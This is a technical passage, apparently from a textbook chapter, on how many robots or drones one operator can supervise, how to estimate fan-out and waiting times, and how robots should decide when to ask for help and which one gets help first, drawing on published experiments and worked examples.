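Unlike the warehouse operator, the participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment often didn't notice calls immediately. Twelve people, most with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, while the operator changed the plans after unexpected events and made sure that weapons were used correctly. Each participant did an easier session with seven events that required a new plan and a harder one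 with 13.

Three people used each of four designs. One design listed the drones' schedules in a table, and another showed them on a timeline. A third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. The most automated design armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Waits from this cause averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for waits during interactions and 35 for waits in the queue. Cummings and Mitchell don't make clear whether these are averages per wait or per session, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so designers shouldn't apply these times to other systems. The proportions are more informative, and suggest that a calculation covering only the queue could miss most of the waiting.

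Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the design. The reduction was 36% even for the most automated design. Its operators no longer had to arm and fire the weapons, but they still had to judge whether those actions were appropriate, change plans and adjust routes. Automation therefore shortened some waits but did not ensure that operators noticed when a drone needed them.

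The design with recommendations did worse than expected. When its users had nothing urgent to do, they kept trying to perfect the schedule, and fixing one conflict sometimes created another. They overlooked drones that needed help while they did this, and long queues formed late in the harder sessions. Their drones waited in the queue as long as the drones of people who had only the table. The corrected formula reflected these difficulties, but the simple one didn't.

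Three people used each design, so the differences between designs could easily reflect differences between the people. The measure of awareness is also indirect. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. This would include an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it without touching the mouse, so the 63% and 72% may be somewhat too high.

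Calls also go unnoticed for longer as the operator gets busier. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found this in experimental data on people supervising several unmanned vehicles. When they added the relation to a computer simulation of the team, the simulation reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for other kinds of team. In the warehouse, the operator of the 12-robot team therefore has a longer queue and is probably also slower to notice new calls. Even with six robots, an average delay of 20 seconds in noticing calls would cut the corrected formula's answer from 8 to about 4.

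### Why the size of the test team changes the answer

The formulas treat neglect time as a property of the robot and its surroundings. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, showed that neglect time also depends on how many robots the person is supervising.

Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from an unfamiliar maze. Any robot still inside after eight minutes was lost. Operators sent robots to objects by dragging markers on a map. To pick up an object, they had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on a robot's video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

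Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The average rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three objects more. Larger teams also fetched objects from deeper in the maze, so these figures understate their benefit. But teams of six lost more robots than teams of four. Some people misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city, and others had too many robots in the maze near the end. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, but noted that it depends on the value of an object relative to a robot, so expensive robots would favour a smaller team.

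*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives the average times. The table adds the results of applying the two formulas to those times and, in the last column, the wait that the queue calculation predicts from each team's IT and NT.

| Robots | IT | NT | WT | Simple formula | Corrected formula | Wait from queue calculation |
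|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 2.2 | 1.8 | 8 s |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 3.2 | 1.8 | 23 s |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 3.8 | 1.7 | 39 s |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 4.3 | 1.6 | 60 s |

Interaction time fell slightly as teams grew, whereas in Olsen and Wood's races extra robots had seemed to make each interaction longer. Neglect time more than doubled, although the robots ran the same software.

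Crandall and Cummings give two reasons why robots in larger teams were neglected for longer. First, people with only two robots had time to micromanage, so they often changed a robot's goal or route when it seemed to behave oddly, which ended a period of neglect that could have continued. People with eight robots concentrated on overall strategy and usually left each robot alone until it reached its goal. Second, larger teams went after objects deeper in the maze, so each trip took longer.

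They measured neglect time from the end of one interaction until the robot reached its goal or the operator chose to deal with it again, which made the effect of micromanagement visible. This measures how long people did leave a robot alone, which may be much shorter than how long they could have. The random lockouts in the earlier maze experiments by Crandall's group avoided this problem, but they also removed the operator's habits from the result.

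The simple formula's estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the team tested. Testing two robots would suggest that a third is too many, while testing eight would give an answer within the observed range. The corrected formula is much more consistent because longer neglect times and longer waits largely cancel out. But its estimate of just under two robots is far too low for a task in which teams of four to six did best.

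Two other methods failed to give the right answer consistently. Averaging the number of active robots, as Olsen and Wood did, gave a reasonable estimate of about four from the eight-robot sessions. It gave lower estimates for smaller teams because people can't keep more robots active than they have. A method based on how well robots perform with and without human attention gave an estimate of three from the two-, four- and eight-robot sessions, but five from the six-robot sessions.

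The queue calculation predicts waits fairly well when it uses IT and NT measured with the same number of robots. Its predictions are then 6% to 16% below the observed waits, and unnoticed robots may account for some of the difference. But with the IT and NT from the two-robot sessions, it would predict a wait of about 105 seconds for eight robots, when the actual wait was 68 seconds. In this experiment, using neglect times from the wrong team size caused much more error than the assumption about random times.

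Crandall and Cummings had more success with a simulation that used the full range of observed behaviour instead of averages. It modelled how robots performed with and without attention, how people chose which robot to help, and how long they took to choose. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction. The predictions followed the observed trends but were slightly pessimistic, and they were least accurate when the researchers used data from two robots to predict the performance of much larger teams. As the team grew, operators' neglect times changed, and the researchers estimated that operators also became less likely to pick the robot that most needed help.

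Participants who found cities faster tended to score higher, and several believed that this step determined their score. Software that helps identify objects on video might therefore raise the limit for a real team more than better navigation would. However, the simulated robots always had their exact positions, so the limit of four to six robots applies only to this simulation.

### Choosing drone fleets with fan-out

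Designers still use the simpler ratio to choose what to test. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it for a system in which a pilot wearing a mixed-reality headset supervises drones that inspect buildings. The pilot sees the drones moving around a miniature three-dimensional city, and can let them fly themselves, change a drone's route, or steer one using its camera.

They first timed three kinds of interaction in trial sessions and estimated how often each drone would need them.

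| Interaction | How often per drone | Time it takes | Share of the pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after charging | once every 526 s | 5 s | 0.9% |
| Change of route | 0.4 times every 420 s | 51 s | 4.9% |
| Manual control, such as after losing satellite positioning | 0.4 times every 420 s | 38 s | 3.6% |

On average, each drone needed an interaction every 263 seconds, and an interaction took 24.8 seconds. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6. The last column gives the same answer, because each drone takes up 9.4% of the pilot's time, and 1/0.094 is 10.6. Restarts are half of all interactions but take up only about a tenth of the interaction time, so automating them would make little difference. Halving the time each route change takes would raise the fan-out to over 14.

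At a fan-out of 10.6, the pilot has no spare time. If calls came at random at these rates, the queue calculation would predict average waits of about 11 seconds with five drones, 39 with ten and 104 with 15. These estimates are rough, because pilots could skip some route changes when busy.

Xu and colleagues tested fleets of five, ten and 15 drones with six experienced pilots, five of them licensed. In each seven-minute session, the pilots had to keep the drones safe and cover as many of 532 inspection points as possible. The researchers paused the simulation three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission and the state of the drones.

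| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, as pilots rated it (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots kept a fairly good overall picture of the mission but lost track of individual drones. Xu and colleagues describe about ten drones as the practical limit. Based on the pilots' awareness scores, the limit may be lower for work where a missed warning is dangerous, because nearly all the loss in awareness of individual drones occurred as the number rose from five to ten.

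The drop in work per drone at 15 is also weak evidence about the pilots' limits. If each of the 532 points counts once, 15 drones could average at most 35.5 points each, even with perfect supervision. The fleet of 15 covered about 90% of the points, so some drones may have had few left to cover near the end. This is the task saturation that Olsen and Wood encountered in their mazes.

As in the maze experiment, pilots changed their methods as the fleet grew. They intervened more and tried to improve the routes with five drones, but mostly relied on the autopilot and reacted to problems with 15. One licensed pilot said five would be comfortable, ten "pushing it", and 15 something to try only in a simulator. Two amateurs preferred 15 because the fleet covered more of the buildings.

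Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper limit for reliable drones and consider five to ten more realistic. Real radio delays and poor video would make interactions longer, and real faults would make them more frequent. The averages are also uncertain because the study had only six pilots, especially for the largest fleet, where pilots' awareness of drone status varied widely.

### Watching as a separate limit

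If vehicles never need help, interaction time is near zero and both fan-out formulas allow almost any number of them, but someone may still have to watch them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* therefore tests monitoring separately from interaction. In the experiment, 24 people monitored three to nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, which the paper attributes largely to differences in the complexity and length of the interactions.

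According to Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, five vehicles were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the person. The limit could be lower if the supervisor also had to help the vehicles, or higher if reliable alerts replaced some of the monitoring. The warehouse calculation gave a limit of nine robots under the 70% rule, but only if the operator can ignore each robot until it signals for attention.

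### Making an estimate

The following procedure gives a range for how many robots one operator can supervise when the robots are similar and do independent jobs. Several operators sharing a fleet would need a different queue calculation.

1. Time each kind of intervention separately, from the moment the operator turns to the robot until she has finished with it. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, obtained both the intervention time and the time needed to understand the situation for different classes of intervention. This shows which kind uses most of the operator's time, as it did for changes of route in the drone study.

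2. Measure NT and IT with trained operators and a team close to the intended size. If possible, use two sizes, such as four and eight robots, and check whether NT changes. Record how long robots wait before anyone attends to them, and separate queues from calls that nobody noticed.

3. Set the limits that matter for the job, such as 70% busy time or no more than one call in 20 waiting over 30 seconds. Then use the queue calculation to find the largest team that stays within them. Under these two limits, the warehouse operator could have nine robots by the first but only six by the second.

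4. Repeat the calculation with less favourable times. If times vary exponentially, the standard error of an average is the average divided by the square root of the number of measurements, so 25 timings give an error of about 20%. For the warehouse, NT is then 110 ± 22 seconds and IT is 10 ± 2. The simple formula's answer ranges from 8 to 17 robots. The 70% rule gives six robots if both times are one standard error worse than measured and 13 if both are one standard error better. With both two standard errors worse, it gives four. Timings from one operator don't show how much operators differ, so the real margin is wider unless the sample includes several people.

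5. Add the time before operators notice a call. If the trial in step 2 used a less busy team, assume that this time will grow. Check separately what happens if a shared fault stops every robot at once.

6. Test the estimated size and at least one size on either side, with enough work for every robot. For the warehouse, this could mean six, nine and 12 robots. Compare completed work, waits and losses, and keep the smaller team if the larger one gains little or loses more robots. If there are too many designs to test with people, a simulation can narrow them down. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, developed a model for predicting how changes to the team or the system would affect performance. The maze results suggest using data from teams close to the size in question.

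## Deciding when a robot should ask for help and which robot is helped first

The queue calculation for the warehouse assumed that a stopped robot calls the operator and that she takes calls in the order they arrive. A designer has to set rules for both. A robot that keeps pushing at a blocked door may never call, while one that calls at every odd sensor reading can fill the operator's day with false alarms. When several robots are stuck at once, the order in which she helps them affects how much work the team loses.

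### Who may switch control

Suppose the search robot from the smoke alarm example can either drive itself to a point on the map or let the operator steer it with a joystick. Under human initiative, only the operator can switch modes. Under machine initiative, only the software can. Under mixed initiative, either can, and each can overrule the other.

Military researchers Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, call automation "adjustable" if the operator chooses when to turn it on during a mission. They call it "adaptive" if software monitors the surroundings or the operator's state and takes over functions in an overload or emergency, on terms the operator agreed to beforehand. Mixed-initiative systems can use both.

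Human initiative fails when the operator is too busy to notice that she should hand over control, or when the radio link drops. Machine initiative covers those cases, but the software may misjudge the situation. Mixed initiative allows the operator and the software to correct each other, but it can also cause conflicts over control of the robot.

Manolis Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham tested these arrangements on a remotely operated robot. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, began with human initiative. Operators did better at a driving task when they could switch between the joystick and the self-driving mode than when they had only one of them. But habits also affected when they switched. One operator switched 37 times in a session, briefly taking over wherever he thought the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners.

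Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then gave the software the power to switch. A planner continually works out how fast the robot would be moving towards its goal if the map were complete and the sensors perfect. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed and smooths the shortfall over time:

new average = 0.06 × current shortfall + 0.94 × old average

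In an early version, the software changed modes whenever this average passed 0.07 metres per second. The researchers chose both numbers by replaying recorded drives and looking for the values that best matched when human operators switched modes. The shortfall can't exceed 0.1 metres per second because the robot's acceleration is limited. Starting from zero, the average passes the threshold after 20 updates if the robot stops completely, but never passes it if the shortfall stays at 0.05 metres per second.

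This version switched so often in a pilot test that the researchers abandoned it. Its replacement sorts shortfalls into overlapping categories of small, medium and large. It switches only if the shortfall is large and the robot isn't reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting itself out of trouble.

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner and made its self-driving worse. In another, the operators had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object, which distracted them from driving.

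| Average per session | Human initiative | Machine initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for one set of drawings | 40 s | 33 s | 35 s |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 44 | 29 | 33 |
| Changes of mode | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The two newer arrangements significantly improved driving time, drawing time and workload, but the differences in collisions were not significant. The same people had done the human-initiative sessions seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. Surprisingly, mixed initiative saved 44 seconds even though the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes, and none for four of the sixteen people. The researchers suggest that operators may have felt free to ignore the robot because they knew the software would step in. Operators learning when to switch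 is a less likely explanation for the machine-initiative result, since they had no control over switching. Performance was still better with about three software-made changes a session than when operators made ten.

### When the person and the software fight over the robot

The results were less encouraging with a real robot in a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for stuffed animals that stood for living and dead victims. The robot's laser gave bad readings near shiny surfaces, a box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

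| Average per session | Teleoperation only | Human initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 39 | 26 | 30 |
| Changes of mode | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

This time the researchers rotated the order of the sessions. Human initiative was significantly faster than teleoperation, while mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either.

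Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts between operators and the software over control. Their software assumes that whoever is driving follows the planner's route fairly closely. When some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past the box, the software registered a loss of progress and took over. The software changed modes 3.4 times per session and the operators 11.7 times, 2.6 more than when only the operators could switch. That increase is about what one would expect if they were undoing most of the software's changes.

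Sessions in which the software made more changes also took longer. The changes may not have caused the delay, because the software responds to slow progress and would make more changes with a slow driver anyway.

To judge that an operator is doing a task badly, a robot needs some idea of what she is trying to do. Panagopoulos (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added information about the operator's state and intent to the Birmingham design and ranked the reasons for switching by how critical they were. In simulation, the new version produced fewer conflicts and collisions than the old one. Developers of such a system could also log how often operators reverse the software's switches within a few seconds. If operators reverse most of them, the robot should propose a switch instead of making it, at least when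 there is time to wait. Barnes and colleagues give collision avoidance as a case where there is no time to wait.

### The cost of asking and the cost of failing

Under machine or mixed initiative, the robot needs a rule for calling a person. Let *p* be the chance that it fails if it carries on alone, *C* the cost of a failure and *H* the cost of help. If help always works, the robot should ask when

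*p* × *C* > *H*

Suppose a failed delivery in the warehouse loses 60 minutes of work and a call for help loses 3 minutes. The robot should then ask for help whenever its chance of failure is above 3/60, or 5%.

The threshold depends on how many problems the operator can fix and how long the robot must wait for help. If the operator can fix only 80% of the problems, the threshold rises to 3/(0.8 × 60), or 6.25%. If the operator can fix all of them but the robot must first wait 3 minutes, help takes 6 minutes and the threshold is 10%. A robot should therefore try harder by itself when the operator is busy, unless *C* includes injuring someone.

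The rule depends on the robot's own estimate of *p*. In a shift of 100 decisions, the true chance of failure might be 1% for 80 decisions, 10% for 15 and 40% for 5. An overconfident robot that underestimates every chance by a factor of five would report 0.2%, 2% and 8%, and would ask for help only with the five riskiest decisions.

| Robot | Calls | Minutes lost to help | Expected minutes lost to failures | Total |
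|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| Overconfident by a factor of 5 | 5 | 15 | 138 | 153 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 258 | 258 |
| Underconfident by a factor of 6 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The timid robot in the bottom row does worst because it treats every 1% chance as 6% and asks about everything. At these costs, a robot that never asked would do better.

If a robot is overconfident by a constant factor, the designer can easily correct for it by comparing the robot's estimates with what happened and lowering the threshold from 5% to 1%. The robot then asks about the right 20 decisions. The problem is much worse if the robot is equally sure of everything, because if it reports 1% for all 100 decisions, no threshold can separate the risky ones from the rest. The average chance of failure is 4.3%, below the original 5% threshold, so the best fixed policy is never to ask. This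 loses 258 minutes, compared with 108 when the robot asks about the right 20 decisions.

### Calibrating a language-model planner

Robots that plan with a large language model often have this problem, since the model's output may sound certain even when its answer is poorly supported. Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented a system called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It addresses the problem with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, because it needs only a record of how reliable that confidence has been in similar cases.

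The language model first writes a short list of possible next steps and gives each a probability. Before the robot goes to work, its designers collect calibration cases, which are instructions for which they know the right step. For each case they compute a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right step

A high score means that the model gave the correct answer a low probability. To set the threshold, the designers sort the scores from *n* cases from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *e*), rounded up, where *e* is the acceptable error rate. For 99 cases and a 10% error target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

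If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold. A robot that keeps every possible step whose score is no higher than the threshold will therefore keep the right one at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.88, so the robot keeps every step whose probability is at least 0.12. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter.

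| Possible step | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plastic bowl | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pick up the metal bowl | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The vaguer instruction leaves two possible steps, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. It goes ahead with the clearer instruction, which leaves only one. If no steps were left, it would also have to ask.

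Now suppose the model is badly overconfident and often assigns the right step a probability of only 0.01 while putting nearly all the probability on a wrong one. Many calibration scores will be 0.99, which will raise the threshold, and the robot will keep almost every step on its list. The robot is safer because it asks for help when it might otherwise have made a mistake, but the operator may have to answer questions all day, since the guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks.

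### What the 90% covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases like the calibration cases, including those in which the robot asks for help. The success rate can be lower for some kinds of instruction, or when the robot acts alone. For example, if the robot asks about 60 tasks in 100 and all ten permitted errors fall among the other 40, it gets a quarter of its unassisted tasks wrong. At the warehouse's costs, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%, so a designer ought to measure the error rate for unassisted actions separately.

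The figure also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration sample. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular robot has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%, and more cases would reduce that variation.

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones. A robot calibrated in one family's kitchen may meet different objects and ways of speaking in the next, and an update to the language model changes all the probabilities. The designers then need new cases to recalibrate the robot. The guarantee covers only the choice of a step, so it doesn't protect against the robot dropping the bowl or the person giving the wrong answer.

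Errors also add up over a long task. If the robot's set of options at each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of including the right choice, all five sets include it only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, using the least confident step in each, so that the 90% applies to the complete task.

### Asking within a budget

A person's answer can also teach the robot. Robots often learn a task by imitating demonstrations, but a small error can put them in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where they have nothing to imitate. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the robot acts for itself while a person shows it the right action in the situations it reaches. The robot then adds these corrections to its training data and retrains.

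In its basic form, this needs a person to watch constantly. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, lets the robot decide when to ask for help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this decision as combining the robot's uncertainty, used as a measure of how novel the situation is, with an estimate of the chance that the task will fail. Uncertainty can be estimated by training several neural networks on different parts of the demonstrations and measuring how much their proposed actions differ. The networks tend to agree where there were many demonstrations and disagree where there were few.

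An unfamiliar situation is not always risky, and a robot can also fail in a familiar one. A new tablecloth may make the networks' predictions disagree although the robot is in no danger. The robot may have seen a peg at the edge of a hole many times, yet that may be where most attempts go wrong. A robot that asked for help only in unfamiliar situations would ask unnecessarily about the tablecloth and fail to ask before jamming the peg.

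The designer sets a budget for how often the robot may call, and the method derives the thresholds from it. If the budget is 50 calls in 1,000 steps, the method sets the thresholds so that about 50 of the last 1,000 steps would have exceeded one or the other. This is convenient for staffing, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how bad a failure would be. But the robot makes about the same number of calls whether or not it needs help. It asks about minor problems in an easy week, and in a hard week it doesn't ask about some risks that the cost rule would have referred to a person. A designer who can estimate *C* and *H* even roughly should check the budget against them.

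### When robots compete for the same person

A robot in a team will ask for help too often if it counts only its own lost time. If two stopped robots wait while a third takes 3 minutes of the operator's time, the team loses 9 minutes of robot time, and the threshold for asking should be 15% instead of 5%.

Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, showed that robots competing for an operator's attention can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by being selfish, but if both are selfish, both do worse than if they had cooperated. In their example, two robots must cross a room by one of three corridors. The shortest is so narrow that the operator must steer, the middle one requires occasional directions from the operator, and the widest requires no help. In a simplified version on a grid, the number of moves to the goal depends on whether each robot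 tries for the route that only one can use.

| | Other robot also tries for the short route | Other robot leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| This robot tries for the short route | 16 moves each | 7 for this robot, 19 for the other |
| This robot leaves it | 19 for this robot, 7 for the other | 11 moves each |

Each robot saves moves by trying for the short route, whatever the other does. If both try for it, they take 16 moves each when they could have taken 11. Goodrich and colleagues wanted robots to learn to resolve this dilemma without a central controller, so that the team could keep working if any one robot was lost. Most later systems take the simpler approach of letting one program or the operator choose which robot gets help.

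### The order of the queue

Suppose three warehouse robots stop at the same moment and need 60, 20 and 10 seconds of help from one operator. She works for 90 seconds in any order, but the order affects how long the robots are idle. If she helps them in the order listed, they restart after 60, 80 and 90 seconds, and the team loses 230 seconds of robot time. If she takes the shortest job first, they restart after 10, 30 and 90 seconds, and the loss falls to 130.

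Shortest job first is the best order for getting robots moving again if every second of waiting does the same harm, but a robot with a difficult problem may wait a long time while easier calls keep arriving. The order also doesn't account for danger. If the robot that needs 60 seconds of help is blocking a main aisle, each second it waits may do ten times as much harm as a second of waiting by the robot that needs 10 seconds. A better rule is then to divide the harm per second of waiting by the length of the job and help the robot with the highest score first. The aisle robot scores 10/60, or about 0.17, and the other scores 1/10, or 0.10, so the operator should clear the aisle first.

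In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan (2007) of Carnegie Mellon University designed a scheduler that prioritizes the tasks that return robots to autonomous work soonest. In simulations of robots surveying an area, the team covered ground much faster with this scheduler than when the person helped robots in the order they asked. They also found that the largest team one person could manage was always at least as big as fan-out. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) adds that this maximum team size depends on the scheduling method and on how much interaction and neglect times vary.

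This may be consistent with Cummings and Mitchell's work, even though they corrected fan-out downwards. In the warehouse, fan-out is 12, but the operator of 12 robots still has some idle time. By the same queue calculation, increasing the team from 12 to 15 would raise the average number of robots working from 9.3 to 10.4. A count of every robot that contributes will therefore exceed fan-out. However, the average wait would also grow from 23 seconds to 39, and Cummings and Mitchell reduce fan-out to account for that wait.

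Distance matters when the operator has to go to the robot in person. Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, studied small farm robots that get stuck between rows of crops, where an operator can't clear a fallen plant remotely. Suppose one robot is stuck five minutes' walk to the west and three more are six, seven and eight minutes to the east. If the operator goes to the nearest first, the robots wait 5, 16, 17 and 18 minutes, a total of 56. If the operator goes east first, they wait 6, 7, 8 and 21 minutes, a total of 42. The paper's method plans a whole route instead of just the next visit, weighing how much further each robot could travel once freed against how far the operator must walk. In a simulated farm, it reduced both the time to finish the job and the time the operator spent working.

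### Directing operators to one alarm at a time

Schedules like these assume that a person will switch to whichever robot the software picks and that switching won't hurt their performance. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, tested that assumption in two simulated searches of an office building. The operators' main job was to spot victims in the robots' camera feeds and mark them on a map. They also had to steer stuck robots back to their routes.

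In one experiment, 30 people each ran six robots in three ways: without alarms, with a panel showing every alarm, and with a single alarm at a time in order of arrival. The delays between a victim appearing on camera and the operator selecting the right robot totaled 1,303 seconds with the full panel and 1,548 with single alarms, hardly better than the 1,559 without alarms. The difference between the two alarm displays was unexpected, because all the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order shouldn't have mattered. Operators found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

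Another 30 people ran eight robots whose failures took different times to repair. Here shortest job first should have won.

| Average per session | All alarms visible | One at a time, by arrival | One at a time, shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Sorting by length worked better than sorting by arrival, but no better than letting people choose for themselves. Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations. People may lose time and awareness when software moves them to an unfamiliar place at a moment they didn't choose, or they may disregard a queue that conflicts with their own plans. However, operators who saw everything were more frustrated and missed more victims than those shown a single alarm, probably because choosing among robots took attention away from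 the cameras. For a team whose main job is to watch video, shortest job first was a reasonable compromise, since it wasn't the worst on any of these measures.

By contrast, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, pilot-tested a different system that showed users all the robots and highlighted a recommended one. Users got confused and preferred the software to switch them between robots automatically. Losing the choice may have bothered them less because they had nothing to do except drive robots.

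### Learning whom the operator would help

In *Scaled Autonomy*, the software learns the order from the operator. She first manages four robots, few enough to watch properly, and the software records which one she steers at each moment. It fits a score *f* to each robot's situation, such that the chance of her choosing robot *i* is

e^*f*(*i*) / (sum of e^*f*(*j*) over all robots *j*)

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator would choose the top robot about 61% of the time and the second about 22% of the time. When she moves on to 12 robots, the software scores all of them and puts her in control of the one with the highest score.

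Comparing robots with each other matters because a method that considers only whether the operator intervened in a given situation treats every robot she left alone as doing fine. She may have left it alone because another robot was in worse trouble. In tests with a simulated operator, whose true preferences the researchers knew, the comparative method picked the same robot as the operator 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

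Twelve people then guided 12 robots through a video game with hazards and health packs, with and without the software's choice. The teams scored significantly higher when they had the software's choice. People also found the job easier, rating it 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. But after seeing their scores, they did not feel significantly more successful.

The software can only be as good as the human habits it copies. Crandall and Cummings found that people micromanage small teams more than large ones, so a model trained with four robots may call for too much intervention with twelve. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the training as the fleet grows.

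### Return on human effort

When robots learn from the help they get, the choice of robot affects the future as well as the present. Hoque and colleagues measure both together. For *N* robots and *M* people,

return on human effort = (*M*/*N*) × successes / (1 + human time)

Human time is measured in hundreds of time steps, and the 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks with 50,000 steps of help. The return is (10/100) × 2,000/(1 + 500), or 0.40. Another method completes only 1,800 tasks but uses 20,000 steps of help, for a return of 0.90. A fleet can score higher while completing fewer tasks, so a designer should also check the number of completed tasks.

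Their own rule sends people first to robots that have stopped and need a reset, then to the most uncertain ones, and then to those most likely to get stuck soon. At the very beginning, however, it leaves stopped robots where they are, because the fleet still performs so badly that a reset robot would soon stop again. People do more good at that stage by demonstrating the task to the other robots. Each helper also stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching.

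In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives and completed more tasks in all three test environments. Its advantage was smaller when the robots were turning a cube in a many-jointed hand. That task was too hard for them to master in the time available, and after each reset they seemed mostly to drop the cube again.

The supervisors in these simulations were programs that had perfect awareness of every robot and could switch between robots instantly, which Lewis and colleagues' operators could not do. When two people supervised four real arms that pushed a block around a table, the rule still did better, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues think one reason is that people's choices vary. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, so the robot becomes uncertain about which to make and asks for help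 it doesn't need.

### Does help reduce the need for help?

If robots learn from each intervention, they should call for help less often. In Hoque and colleagues' simulations, the return on human effort rose over time, meaning the fleet improved faster than the hours of help increased. The rise was smaller with real robot arms and people. Swamy and colleagues retrained their robots on the corrections from the 12-robot sessions and found no significant improvement. They suspect that the software had switched people between robots too rarely to collect enough instructive examples.

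Later work on single robots has gone better. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues had real robot arms practise by trial and error while a person occasionally took over. After one to two and a half hours of training, the arms succeeded almost every time at tasks such as inserting parts into a circuit board, and the person had to step in less and less as training went on. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that combining practice with human corrections roughly halved its robots' failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. Halving the failure rate could have a large effect under the warehouse's cost rule, because a robot whose chance of failure falls from 8% to 4% on every delivery goes from always asking for help to never asking.

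The practice runs in *Reverse to Advance* show that such training can require little human attention. But one run with little need for help doesn't establish a trend, and the need could return with new objects or in a new building.

How often a robot gets help can also be a misleading measure of its skill. A robot with a fixed budget for help, like ThriftyDAgger's, keeps asking at about the same rate however much it improves, because its thresholds adjust to its recent experience. If a person decides when to step in, interventions may fall because that person has stopped watching closely. A fairer test is to have the robot occasionally work without help on tasks it hasn't practised and count how often it fails.

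## Commanding groups of robots instead of single robots

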